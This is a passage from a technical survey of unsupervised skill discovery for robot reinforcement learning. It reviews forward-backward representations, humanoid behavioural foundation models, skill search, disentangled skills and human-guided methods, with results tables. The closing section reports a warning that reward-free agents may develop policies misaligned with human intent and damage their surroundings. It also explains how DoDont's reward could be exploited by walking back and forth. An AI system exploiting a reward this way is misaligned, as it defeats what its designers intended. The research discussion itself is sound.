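where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the stored experience that lies in state $s'$. The forward network $F$ summarises where skill $z$ will go, and the backward network $B$ summarises how the agent can get to a state. The agent also trains each skill to choose the action that maximises $F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$.

To obtain a value, we multiply the expected visits by the reward and add them up:

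$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx \sum_{s'} F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)B(s)\big].$$

The code $z_r$ for a new reward is therefore the average of the reward times $B(s)$ over stored states. The value of skill $z_r$ for the new reward is $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top} z_r$, and the skill already takes the action that maximises this value in every state. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own values is optimal, so no further training is needed.

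Suppose an agent has stored four states equally often, with $B$ equal to $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. If the reward is 1 in the first state and 0.5 in the second, the code is $(0.25, 0.125)$. Adding a penalty of −1 in the third state changes the code to $(0.5, 0.125)$, which points more directly away from that state's $B$. To reach a single state, the agent can use that state's $B$ as the code.

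*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves that an exact FB representation encodes an optimal policy for every reward. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a set of skills learned by maximizing mutual information can leave out optimal policies, because FB has a continuous range of codes and a different objective. But Touati and colleagues note that an exact representation in a continuous environment needs infinitely many dimensions. With finitely many dimensions, FB guarantees optimal policies only for rewards in the span of $B$, which is the same kind of limit that successor features have.

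### Eleven methods with the same experience

Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten ways of choosing features for successor features. They tested the methods on 20 goals in a maze and on four tasks each for the walker, the quadruped and a two-legged cheetah, and ran every experiment with ten seeds.

Most of the agents did not explore for themselves. They learned from stored experience that RND, APS or ProtoRL agents had collected. The APS method was the exception because it could learn only from its own data. Neither the data collection nor the learning used a task reward. The experimenters then revealed each robot task through 10,000 rewarded samples, and in the maze they gave the agent the goal directly.

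The reference agent was TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, trained on the same stored experience with the task's rewards added. FB averaged 81% of TD3's performance. The next-best method reached 74% with Laplacian features, which change little from one step to the next but differ widely across the environment. No other method did consistently well.

The 81% partly hides how much FB depends on the experience supplied. Poor data lowers TD3's score as well, so the ratio can remain high. FB's own returns, averaged over each robot's tasks, show the dependence more clearly:

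| Source of the experience | Maze | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 710 | 654 | 513 | 606 |
| APS | 410 | 600 | 583 | 690 |
| ProtoRL | 326 | 666 | 504 | 222 |

The data source hardly matters for the walker, but changing it from APS to ProtoRL reduces the quadruped's return by two thirds. An agent cannot calculate a good policy for places and movements missing from its data.

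APS was much better at collecting experience than at using it. On data collected by APS, the walker averaged 71 and the quadruped 282 with APS's own features, compared with 600 and 690 with FB. This is a poor result for mutual-information features, although another discriminator might have done better.

Results in the maze confirmed the problem with using position as a feature. Agents whose features came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and then reconstructs it, averaged no more than 7 there. Touati and colleagues think position already described the state so well that the autoencoder could not improve on it. On the quadruped, agents using the features of an untrained network averaged 695 with APS's data, slightly more than FB. High scores on those four tasks are therefore weak evidence of good features.

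Touati and colleagues chose the training settings by hand on the walker with RND's data, partly based on task performance. They used the same settings everywhere except the maze, which limits the risk of tuning the methods to each task. All the environments were deterministic, so the results may not carry over to noisy ones.

### Other assumptions about the reward

HILP (Park and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure of distance similar to METRA's. The distance between two states' features represents how hard it is to get from one to the other (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). HILP learns from supplied trajectories without reward labels (*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, 2026). It still approximates a new reward as a weighted sum of features, and those features are designed for reaching goals. They may therefore be better suited to a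 reward for reaching a place than to one for moving in a certain style.

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) does not assume that the reward is a weighted sum. Its agent also learns from supplied trajectories, but it trains on many varied, randomly generated reward functions. A network converts a sample of states and their rewards into a code, and the agent learns to act well under the reward function that the code represents. For a new task, the agent needs only a small number of states labelled with their rewards.

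This approach assumes that the new reward resembles the random ones closely enough for the network to encode it. The choice of random rewards thus plays the same role as Ollivier's prior, and someone has to make it before the task is known. Frans and colleagues report that their agents often did better than earlier zero-shot methods on simulated robots.

### A humanoid with 29 hours of human movement

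These tests used fairly simple bodies. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) applied FB to a simulated humanoid whose state is described by 358 numbers and each action by 69. A behavioural foundation model is an agent that learns from experience without rewards and can then produce policies for many different tasks. Tirinzoni and colleagues argue that exploration alone is unlikely to find useful movements for such an unstable body, so they also gave the agent recordings of people.

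The recordings came to about 29 hours of motion capture, including walking, dancing and household activities. They contain body positions but neither rewards nor the motor commands that would reproduce them. The agent also collected 30 million steps of its own experience in the simulator. Its training method, FB-CPR, combines the two sources:

1. The agent turns each recorded movement into a code by averaging $B(s)$ over its states.
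2. It runs skills with these codes, with codes for reaching particular states, and with random codes.
3. A discriminator learns to tell the recorded states for a code from the states that the agent's skill reaches.
4. The agent improves each skill on two measures, the usual FB value and a value for making its movements resemble the recordings.

Unlike DIAYN's discriminator, this one rewards a skill for looking like a person's movement, not for being different from the agent's other skills.

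Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the model, Meta Motivo, on 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 recorded movements that were not used in training. They compared it with specialist agents, each trained for a single reward, pose or movement. ASE is an earlier method that also learns from motion capture and needs no further training.

| Agent | Average return on the rewards | Poses reached | New movements followed |
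|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 249.7 | 98% | 94% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | 66% | 84% |
| ASE | 105.7 | 22% | 40% |

The smaller model achieved 61% of the specialists' performance and the larger one 72%, averaging the percentages across rewards. Labeling stored states with the new reward, calculating the code and running a 300-step episode took about 12 seconds. A planner with access to the true simulator scored 17.8% higher than the smaller model but took at least half an hour per episode.

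Return does not measure everything people might want from the robot. When 50 people compared videos of the 45 reward tasks, they judged that Meta Motivo and the specialists had completed a similar share of them. They found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists' in 4%. The reward functions did not score human likeness, so this quality came from the motion capture data.

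Meta Motivo's result is not evidence of skill discovery from scratch, because the recordings show the agent how people balance and move. The agent struggled where the recordings were of little help, such as with movements on the ground. It also cannot handle objects or navigate an environment, because it senses only its own body.

FB contributed more than encoding the recordings. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed the FB value from step 4, performance fell on both rewards and recorded movements. They also trained FB, without the motion-capture guidance, on all 30 million steps that an FB-CPR agent had collected. It did much worse than FB-CPR, so good coverage was not enough when the agent could neither collect its own experience nor use the recordings to guide its skills.

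*BFM-Zero* (2025) extends the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. One policy can follow a movement, reach a pose or pursue a reward without retraining. To transfer the policy from simulation to the robot, the designers varied the simulated physics and added extra rewards to steer behaviour during training (reward shaping), so these skills also depend a good deal on human choices.

Not every model called a "behaviour foundation model" can accept a new reward. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) also applies the term to MaskedMimic and HOVER, which learn policies that take goals as input. A user can ask such a model for a pose or a movement, but must first turn a reward such as "move quickly while keeping low" into goals.

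### Finding a better code after the first guess

The gap between Meta Motivo and the specialists could mean that the model lacks the right skills, or that the regression picks the wrong ones. Sikchi and colleagues tested the second possibility by searching for better codes once the reward was known. This search is much easier than retraining the policy, because a code has a few hundred numbers while the policy network has millions of weights.

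The test covered four kinds of model (FB, HILP, a related method called PSM, and FB-CPR) on 64 tasks, 45 of them for the humanoid. The first three had learned from supplied exploration data, while FB-CPR had learned from its own experience and motion capture.

One of their two methods, ReLA, corrects for the part of the reward that the features miss. The model can already calculate a skill's value for the fitted reward. ReLA trains a small extra critic to estimate the value of whatever remains, then adjusts the code to raise the total. The other method, LoLA, needs no new critic:

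1. It draws several codes from a normal distribution centred on the code from the regression.
2. It runs each one for a fixed number of steps from the same state and adds up the reward.
3. It adds the pre-trained model's estimate of the value still to come.
4. It compares each code's total with the average of the others and moves the centre of the distribution towards the better codes.

For example, if three codes score 10, 14 and 18, the differences between each score and the average of the other two are −6, 0 and +6. LoLA therefore moves towards the third code and away from the first.

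Sikchi and colleagues report improvements of 10–40% over the zero-shot policies within a few tens of episodes. Since the skills never changed, the models already contained better skills than the regression had found. LoLA also avoided the initial drop in performance that fine-tuning all of an agent's weights often causes. A gain of 10–40% would lift a model at 61% of specialist performance to between 67% and 85%.

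This is no longer zero-shot transfer, because the agent has to collect new rewarded experience and learn from it. But thirty humanoid episodes of 300 steps total only 9,000 steps, less than a tenth of URLB's fine-tuning budget. LoLA also has to return the robot to states it visited earlier to compare codes fairly, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with a real robot.

Researchers are also trying to improve the first guess. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) looks for alternatives to the regression. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) works on the representation instead. It analyses when an exact FB representation can exist and how its approximation converges in practice, and proposes a simpler method, one-step FB. In the experiments, one-step FB came far closer than FB to the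 representation it was meant to learn, and its zero-shot performance was 24% better on average across ten simulated control environments. The paper also reports that its zero-shot policies were an efficient starting point for fine-tuning.

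## On which tasks do task-agnostic skills fail to help?

Learned skills help most when the task is navigation. A planner used DADS skills to reach distant goals, and four of the five tasks in the METRA paper required the robot to reach a location. Gehring, Synnaeve and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* that much of the work on skill discovery assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that skills should control a robot's centre of mass. This works well for navigation but helps less when a robot has to place its feet carefully, control several things at once, handle objects or start somewhere unfamiliar.

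### Skills that are too coarse or too fine

A controller using skills that move the whole body forward can cover a lot of ground with few decisions, but it cannot put a foot on a particular step. Skills that also set the position of each foot allow precise movements, but the controller then has to search through many more combinations, most of which are useless.

Gehring and colleagues measured how much this trade-off matters, using skills trained to reach targets rather than to maximize mutual information. They chose five features of a simulated two-legged walker: its forward position, its height, the angle of its torso and the position of each foot. They then trained one network in an empty environment to reach random target values for any of the $2^5 - 1 = 31$ combinations of these features. A controller that uses the combination of forward position and height sets targets for those two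 and leaves the rest of the body to the skill.

They trained a separate controller with each combination on each of seven tasks. In six tasks, the walker gets a reward only for an achievement such as clearing a hurdle, passing under a bar or shooting a ball at a goal. In the seventh, it gets a reward for every step it keeps a pole balanced.

No combination was best on all seven tasks. Controlling forward position, height and torso angle worked well on most of them, but poorly for crossing gaps and shooting the ball. Controlling all five features allowed some progress on every task, but a more specific combination usually did better. The table shows average returns over nine runs after 7.5 million steps on each task:

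| Task | No practice | DIAYN | All five features | Best fixed combination | Combination chosen during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | 2.2 | 9.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Low bars | −0.1 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| Hurdles and low bars | 0.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Stairs | 5.0 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Gaps | 0.1 | 3.4 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| Ball | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
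| Pole | 866.8 | 839.9 | 789.5 | 868.2 | 876.0 |

DIAYN had access to the same five features. Its skills were clearly better than no practice on the hurdles, bars and stairs, but almost useless for the ball. No kind of skill clearly helped on the pole task, where the best result was only nine points above that of the agent without practice, whose runs had a standard deviation of 104. The pole task gives a reward at every step, so the agent does not need help finding one, and balancing requires such quick reactions that the controller had to make a new decision at every step anyway.

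The last column shows results for HSD-3, Gehring and colleagues' remedy, which adds another level of control. One policy picks the combination of features, a second picks their target values, and the skill moves the agent toward those targets. On the stairs, the agent mostly set targets for its torso on the way up, then controlled its right foot explicitly on the way down. HSD-3 did better on the stairs and the ball than the best fixed combination, which was found by training controllers for all 31 combinations. The differences on the gaps are much smaller than the variation between runs.

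The remedy had limits on a more complex body. With a 21-joint humanoid, no skill-based agent made significant progress on the gaps or the ball. Skills that were too fine failed on the low bars. HSD-3 learned to pass under the bars using skills that control only forward movement and leaning, but a controller that always had to set every feature never discovered how.

### Skills that change several things at once

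Even skills of the right size can be hard to combine. Suppose each of a car's skills controls its speed, steering and headlights together. To turn on only the headlights, a controller has to find a skill that happens to leave the speed and steering unchanged.

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, call skills entangled when each one affects several things at once, and estimate how many extra trials they require. With $N$ things to control and $k$ settings for each, there are $k^N$ combinations, and in the worst case a controller has to try them all. If the skill code has a separate component for each thing, $k$ trials can be enough, because each trial shows the effect of one setting of every component. With five settings each, that means 5 trials instead of 125 for three things, and 5 instead of about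 9.8 million for ten.

The saving shrinks when one component depends on another, as the position of a computer mouse depends on the hand. The agent then has to try every pair of settings, which takes 25 trials in this example. The calculation also assumes that the agent knows which components are independent, but an ordinary controller has to learn this from its rewards.

Hu and colleagues' method, DUSDi, divides the state into $N$ parts, called factors, and gives each factor $S^i$ its own component of the code, $Z^i$. It then maximises

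$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[I(S^i;Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i};Z^i)\Big],$$

where $S^{\neg i}$ is everything except factor $i$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. Each component should therefore be easy to recognise from its own factor and hard to recognise from the others.

The penalty is weak compared with the reward. If a component has five settings, it gains $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats per step over a blind guess when it becomes fully recognisable from its own factor. If it also becomes fully recognisable from the other factors, it loses only a tenth of that, 0.16 nats. Hu and colleagues keep the penalty small because some side effects are unavoidable, such as when a robot must use one object as a tool to move another. The penalty is also approximate, because a poorly trained discriminator can make skills look less entangled than they are.

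DUSDi nevertheless separated the components well. Hu and colleagues measured how far each component affects only one factor, using a standard score between 0 and 1. In a simple shooting game, DUSDi scored 0.864, while an agent with the same divided code but DIAYN's objective scored 0.016. The results were similar for a simulated household robot (0.833 against 0.017). Yet in the shooting game, the DIAYN agent's code predicted the states visited almost as accurately as DUSDi's, scoring 0.821 against 0.897. An agent can therefore do well on DIAYN's objective with almost completely entangled skills.

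After four million steps of practice, Hu and colleagues froze the skills and trained a controller on 13 tasks. In one group of tasks, the controller directed ten agents, each of which had to use its own station, sometimes in a set order. In another, the household robot had to read instructions on a screen and operate appliances with a remote control. DUSDi outperformed DIAYN on these tasks, and METRA and CSD on most of them. On the walker, which only had to run or reach a place, DUSDi did about as well as the earlier methods. Hu and colleagues had expected this, because the walker tasks do not require the controller to manage several things at once.

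DUSDi had some help in this comparison because it received the state already divided into useful factors, although in one environment it also worked from images after another network had learned to separate the objects. In the ten-agent environment, DUSDi could express all 9.8 million combinations, while DIAYN had only 4,096 codes because it would have struggled to learn so many separate skills. Expressing more combinations is part of what makes a divided code useful, but it means the comparison does not test the penalty alone.

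DUSDi's skills can still have side effects. In two environments from *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), DUSDi's skills for controlling a resource or a treasure damaged nearby green cells, and the agent did not clean itself after stepping in mud. DUSDi's formula suggests that this happens because the penalty is zero when every skill damages the cells equally, since the damage then gives no information about the code. The paper's focused skills avoided these side effects. In a four-room environment, sequences of focused skills also explored three times as efficiently as sequences of unfocused ones, measured by the share of states they could reach.

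### Skills that move the robot but not the objects

DIAYN can give a robot arm the maximum reward without the arm ever moving an object. If the arm holds sixteen different poses without touching anything, and the discriminator recognises each pose with certainty, learning to lift a kettle cannot increase the reward. Moving an object is also harder to learn, because the arm has to reach the object before its movements can affect it.

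*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), the paper that introduced CSD, compared skill discovery methods in a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave, turning a light switch and moving a kettle. Each method learned 16 skills over 40,000 episodes. CSD learned to perform 10 of the 13 tasks on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS. The paper attributes the earlier methods' low counts to their focus on varying the robot's own state.

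CSD gives more weight to changes that are hard to make. Once the agent can slide a cabinet door, that change gets less weight, and the agent can gain more by moving on to the kettle or the microwave. The counts show which tasks the skills already perform without a reward, but not how quickly a controller would learn to use the skills.

Learning to move each object separately may not be enough either. A robot that can swing a hammer and push a nail still cannot drive the nail into a board. *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) therefore trains skills for interactions between objects. The agent learns models of how objects affect each other, uses them to identify possible interactions, and practises producing varied outcomes of a chosen one. The paper reports that this method brings about relevant interactions more often than other methods and performs better on later tasks, especially difficult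 ones with many variables.

Skills that include precise control of the right part of the body can make up for a lack of practice with objects, at least when one good kick is enough. Gehring and colleagues' walker practised without a ball, but HSD-3 still learned to score with one because the skills gave the walker enough control of its feet.

More recent methods still have trouble manipulating objects. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduces GenDa, which builds on METRA. In a simulated kitchen, GenDa covered more tasks than METRA, CSF, DIAYN or CIC. But like METRA, it rewards large movements, and Park, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this hinders the small, precise movements needed for delicate manipulation.

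### Skills that work only where the agent learned them

GenDa is designed mainly to make skills work in more places. METRA's policy receives the robot's absolute position as input, and during practice the robot always starts from the same point. The network can therefore learn leg movements that work only at particular positions. When Park, Oh and colleagues started a METRA-trained humanoid from other points, the same skill code produced different paths.

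They then froze the skills and trained a controller for 20,000 steps to reach random goals. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot succeeded, averaged over four seeds:

| Robot and starting point | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

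METRA's quadruped did about as well as GenDa's from the usual start but almost never reached the goal from random starts. Random starts also make the task harder for the controller, which may partly explain why GenDa's scores fell too. With more training, a controller that is given the robot's position might learn which code works in each place, but then the skills would save much less time.

Sharma and colleagues had avoided this problem in DADS by removing Ant's position from the inputs by hand. GenDa learns what to remove. An encoder turns the state $s$ into a summary $\ell$, which replaces the state as the policy's input, and trains to maximise

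$$I(\ell; s) - I(\ell; \phi(s)).$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned space like METRA's, which mostly represents where the robot is, so the summary keeps what $\phi$ leaves out, such as the robot's posture. This works only if $\phi$ captures the surroundings and not the movement.

GenDa also updates the codes attached to old experience, because the behaviour that a code produces changes during training. The table doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, so Park, Oh and colleagues also tested the quadruped without the encoder. It still covered a lot of ground during practice, so measuring coverage there would not have revealed that it did badly from random starts.

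The encoder also helped with changes in appearance. With the encoder, a quadruped that learned from images covered 331 squares of floor against the original background, 268 (81%) against plain backgrounds it had never seen, and 206 (62%) against colour gradients. Without the encoder, coverage fell to 41% and 23% of its original level, respectively.

*IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) tested what an agent could carry over to entirely new arrangements of rooms, a larger change than a new start or background. The agent learned skills in one two-room layout with VIC's objective and a fixed prior, plus a penalty for using information about the skill code to choose actions. With this penalty, the agent tends to rely on the code only in states where the choice of skill matters, and the paper treats these states as useful subgoals.

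In a new layout, they discarded the skills and trained a new policy to reach a goal. It received the task reward plus a bonus for visiting possible subgoals, which shrank as the agent visited the same state more often. For comparison, they calculated a similar bonus from DIAYN and another from visit counts alone, which requires no practice:

| Source of the bonus | Five small rooms | Six rooms of up to size 25 |
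|---|---|---|
| IR-VIC | 99.4% | 92.9% |
| Visit counts alone | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| Untrained network | 98.8% | 79.5% |
| DIAYN | 95.4% | 0.1% |

In small rooms, practice made no useful difference to how often the agent reached the goal. In large rooms, the agent reached the goal six percentage points more often with IR-VIC's bonus than with one based on counting visits, but DIAYN's bonus almost completely prevented it from learning the task. This shows that information from practice can be worse than none when the surroundings change. The experiment did not test DIAYN's skills, though, because the new policy did not run them.

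### Was the behaviour missing, hidden or destroyed?

A low score after fine-tuning can have very different explanations. The agent may never have learned the behaviour that the task needs, in which case it needs better practice. It may have learned the behaviour but failed to pick it, in which case a better controller would help. Or it may have picked the right skill and then ruined it during fine-tuning. Three measurements on the same agent and task would tell these failures apart:

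| Failure | Best result from a long search over frozen skills | Result with the skills the agent picks, still frozen | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Low | Low | Low |
| Learned but not found | High | Low | Low |
| Found but destroyed | High | High | Low |

The search for a useful skill has to use the task's starting points and surroundings. Otherwise, METRA's quadruped would appear to have one that it cannot perform from most places.

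The search is easy if one skill is enough, since the agent can try each one in turn. But if the task requires a sequence of ten choices from sixteen skills, there are $16^{10}$ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. A practical substitute for trying them all is to train a controller over the frozen skills for much longer than the task normally allows. If the controller succeeds, the skills were good enough, but if it fails, either the behaviour is missing or the controller still hasn't found it.

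The kitchen experiment with CSD comes close to the right measurement for behaviour that the agent never learned, because it counts how many of the tasks at least one skill can already perform. The intrinsic reward is not a reliable substitute for this count. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated quadruped to perform 100 skills. When one discriminator received the robot's full motion, including its joints, the reward rose faster than in any other version, but in most of the skills the robot stood still in different poses. These skills covered 22.2% of the possible range of speeds and body orientations, compared with 58.7% when there were three discriminators, each limited to a different part of the observation.

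That coverage figure leaves out joint angles, so the motionless skills' varied poses don't count towards it. This is reasonable if the later task is walking, but the poses might be useful for another task. Even good coverage doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the right behaviour, because a set of skills learned by maximising mutual information can leave out optimal policies, and longer training can replace a useful skill with a useless one.

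Sikchi and colleagues' search for better codes, described earlier, is direct evidence that an agent can learn a skill and then fail to find it. The evidence from controllers is less clear. Gehring and colleagues found that DIAYN visited more states on four of the walker tasks but did not earn higher returns. This suggests that exploration was not the main problem, but an agent can reach a hurdle without having a skill that can clear it.

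Hu and colleagues suspect that CIC failed on their tasks because its reward does not require skills to be distinguishable, which would make it hard for a controller to learn what each code does. This is plausible, especially since CIC did well on URLB, where the agent only had to pick one skill and fine-tune it. But Hu and colleagues did not run a long search over CIC's frozen skills, so those skills may also have lacked the behaviour the tasks needed.

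The experiments with frozen skills cannot show whether fine-tuning destroys a good skill, because the skills never change. To test this, researchers would have to record the agent's return throughout fine-tuning and compare it with the return of a frozen copy of the initial skill. A temporary drop would not show that the skill was destroyed, since the agent might recover and end up better than before.

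DIAYN's failure on URLB's robot arm, where it scored 15%, could have any of three causes. Its sixteen skills may not have included a way to reach the targets, the agent may have picked the wrong skill in its short trial period, or a critic trained to value recognisable behaviour may have steered it away from the right one. Mazzaglia and colleagues found that a DIAYN agent struggled to reach the arm's targets even before any further learning, which suggests that the skills lacked the necessary behaviour. But they tested separately trained agents, so their result does not establish the cause in the URLB runs. The 15% was measured after fine-tuning, so identifying the cause would also require measuring the same agent's skills before fine-tuning.

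## How much does advance knowledge of the task improve the skills?

A person who knows roughly what a robot will have to do can pass on some of that knowledge before practice begins. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with DIAYN's four-legged Ant, which later had to visit the corners of a square in order. Normally the discriminator guesses the skill from Ant's full state of 111 numbers. In this variant it received only $f(s)$, the robot's centre of mass, and the intrinsic reward became

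$$r = \ln q(z \mid f(s)) - \ln p(z).$$

Suppose Ant has sixteen skills, each of which holds a different pose with the centre of mass in the same place. A discriminator that receives the full state can recognise every pose, so each skill earns the maximum reward. If it receives only the centre of mass, it has to guess, and each skill earns nothing. The agent must now take each skill to a different place. In general,

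$$I(f(S);Z) \le I(S;Z),$$

so removing part of the state can make skills harder to tell apart but never easier. The restriction rules out some easy ways of being distinct, but sixteen spots a few centimetres apart would still earn the full reward if the discriminator could separate them.

With this hint, the meta-controller earned more reward on the waypoint task than it did with plain DIAYN's skills. Eysenbach and colleagues show the gain in a learning curve but don't give a number for it (the most Ant could earn was 5). They call the improvement unsurprising because the agent had more supervision.

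Choosing the centre of mass takes a person almost no time, but it gives the method a lot of information about the task, because whoever chose it knew that the reward would depend on Ant's position. If the task had been to lift one foot, the same restriction would have removed most of the incentive to practise anything useful. DADS's navigation results also relied on a position hint, and DIAYN received five hand-chosen features in Gehring and colleagues' obstacle tasks. These results are evidence that skills help when someone can say in advance which part of the state will matter, but not that fully task-agnostic skills do.

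The coloured floor in METRA's image experiments was a milder hint of the same kind. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee et al., 2024) reports that METRA cannot learn varied behaviour from images without the coloured floor.

### Describing states in words

Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, let the user give the hint as a written prompt. Their method, LGSD, measures the distance between two states as follows:

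1. A fixed program writes out each state's coordinates as text.
2. A large language model, GPT-4 Turbo, describes the state in the way the prompt asks.
3. Another network turns each description into a vector.
4. The distance $d_{\text{lang}}$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The rest works much like METRA, except that the limit on each step in the learned space is now

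$$\lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \le d_{\text{lang}}(s, s').$$

If a movement leaves the description unchanged, the step has length zero and earns nothing.

In the main test, a robot arm started as far as possible from a cube. The prompt specified the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and the cube's position after that. The agent could therefore earn reward by first approaching the cube and then pushing it. Across 200 randomly chosen skills, the cube moved 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the next-best method. METRA, LSD and CSD also moved the cube, but DIAYN and DADS did not.

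The other five methods had no hint about which of the 16 numbers in the state mattered, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the hint from the benefit of language. The prompt names the coordinates to report, and the language model does little more than copy them or calculate a distance, which a few lines of code could also do. Running METRA on those quantities alone would have shown whether the language model added anything. A separate demonstration seems to draw more on the language model's knowledge. With four objects on the table, the arm learned to move only the edible ones, a banana and a can of meat.

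Rho and colleagues also trained a controller over the frozen skills to take Ant to one distant goal, or to four goals in turn. The controller learned faster and got more reward with LGSD's skills than with those of the other five methods, though they report this only as curves. They explain the difference by LGSD's focus on Ant's horizontal position, whereas the other methods train skills to change all 39 numbers of the state. If they are right, this gain has the same source as the one DIAYN got from using the centre of mass.

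### Preferences and labels from a person

A person can also judge the behaviour as it develops. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) collected preferences between pairs of trajectories, trained a model to predict them, and restricted skill discovery to the regions the model rated as desirable.

The same three researchers later argued that preferences are inefficient when people want many kinds of behaviour. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), they propose SRSD, in which a person instead labels 25-step clips with either a category, such as "running", or "irrelevant". A network learns to predict these labels. Part of each skill's code specifies a category, and the agent is rewarded when the network assigns its behaviour to that category, as well as for exploring and for making skills distinguishable.

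Their argument for labels is a calculation. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest fall evenly into 16 categories. A label is informative whenever the clip is relevant, which happens half the time. A preference query has to concern one chosen category, and it helps only if the first clip belongs to that category and the second does not. The probability of this is

$$\frac{0.5}{16}\Big(1 - \frac{0.5}{16}\Big) \approx 0.03.$$

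With 1,400 queries spread over the categories, a person would provide about 44 informative labels per category but fewer than three informative preferences. With four categories the relative gap is much smaller, at 175 labels to 38 preferences. Results in a simple navigation world were consistent with this. The preference-based method, HaSD, covered the desired areas noticeably worse once there were four or more of them, while SRSD still covered them all fairly evenly.

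Hussonnois and colleagues' main test used four simulated robots, two million steps of practice and URLB's fine-tuning procedure. After fine-tuning, SRSD was more likely than not to beat each alternative, including CIC, HaSD and an agent with no practice, on a randomly chosen task. Before fine-tuning, its advantage over HaSD was too small to be statistically clear. These probabilities don't measure how much better SRSD performed.

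The experimenters simulated the 1,400 labels from the reward functions of the test tasks instead of collecting them from people, and they used the test tasks as the categories. The labels therefore drew on task rewards over $1{,}400 \times 25 = 35{,}000$ steps, none of which count towards the 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. So SRSD's comparison with CIC measures how much early information about the tasks helps, not which method practises better without it. Even with only 40 labels, SRSD's skills did better before fine-tuning than those of ComSD, a related method without human feedback.

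Hussonnois and colleagues ran one trial with human labels, in the navigation world with four desired areas. They supplied 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes, and the agent learned skills similar to those it had learned from simulated labels. At that pace, 1,400 labels would take a little over an hour. But they knew the task well and judged still pictures of paths, which is easier than judging whether a robot is running properly. Even so, their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside the target area.

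### Unwanted skills

Laskin and colleagues warn in the URLB paper that agents trained without an extrinsic reward may also develop policies that are not aligned with human intent. As robots become more capable, they write, such agents could inadvertently harm themselves or their surroundings. They call for research on keeping exploration within broad human preferences, such as not damaging the environment.

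URLB itself does not measure this, but Kim and colleagues did. Their method, DoDont, learns from videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour. A classifier looks at two successive frames and estimates the probability $\hat{p}(s,s')$ that they come from a wanted video. The agent then earns METRA's reward multiplied by this probability:

$$r = \hat{p}(s,s')\,\big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z.$$

If the classifier gives 0.9 to a running step and 0.1 to a rolling step, running earns nine times as much reward as rolling for the same progress.

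Most of the experiments with walking robots used four videos of wanted behavior and four of unwanted behavior. In one experiment, the wanted videos showed a quadruped running and the unwanted ones showed random movement. METRA's quadruped mostly learned to roll, while DoDont's learned to run upright and covered more ground. It ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. With one video of each kind, it still learned to run in several directions. In another experiment, the unwanted videos showed rolling or flipping, which could damage a real robot, and DoDont largely avoided both.

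A third experiment treated the left side of the environment as hazardous. METRA's skills spread over both sides, whereas DoDont's stayed mainly on the right. The score added one point for each safe state covered and subtracted one for each hazardous state. A robot that covers 60 safe states and 20 hazardous ones therefore gets the same score as one that covers 40 safe states and never enters the hazard. The score also comes from skills sampled for evaluation, so it doesn't measure how often the robot entered the hazard while practising, which would matter more for a real robot near a drop.

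The formula also doesn't forbid any behavior, since an unwanted step earns close to nothing instead of a penalty. As a result, an agent can collect reward by walking back and forth, which earns nothing under METRA. Suppose steps to the right have a weight of one and steps to the left a weight of zero. An agent whose code points right then gains reward on every step to the right and loses none on the way back. Walking steadily to the right still earns twice as much per step, so this may matter only when the agent runs out of room.

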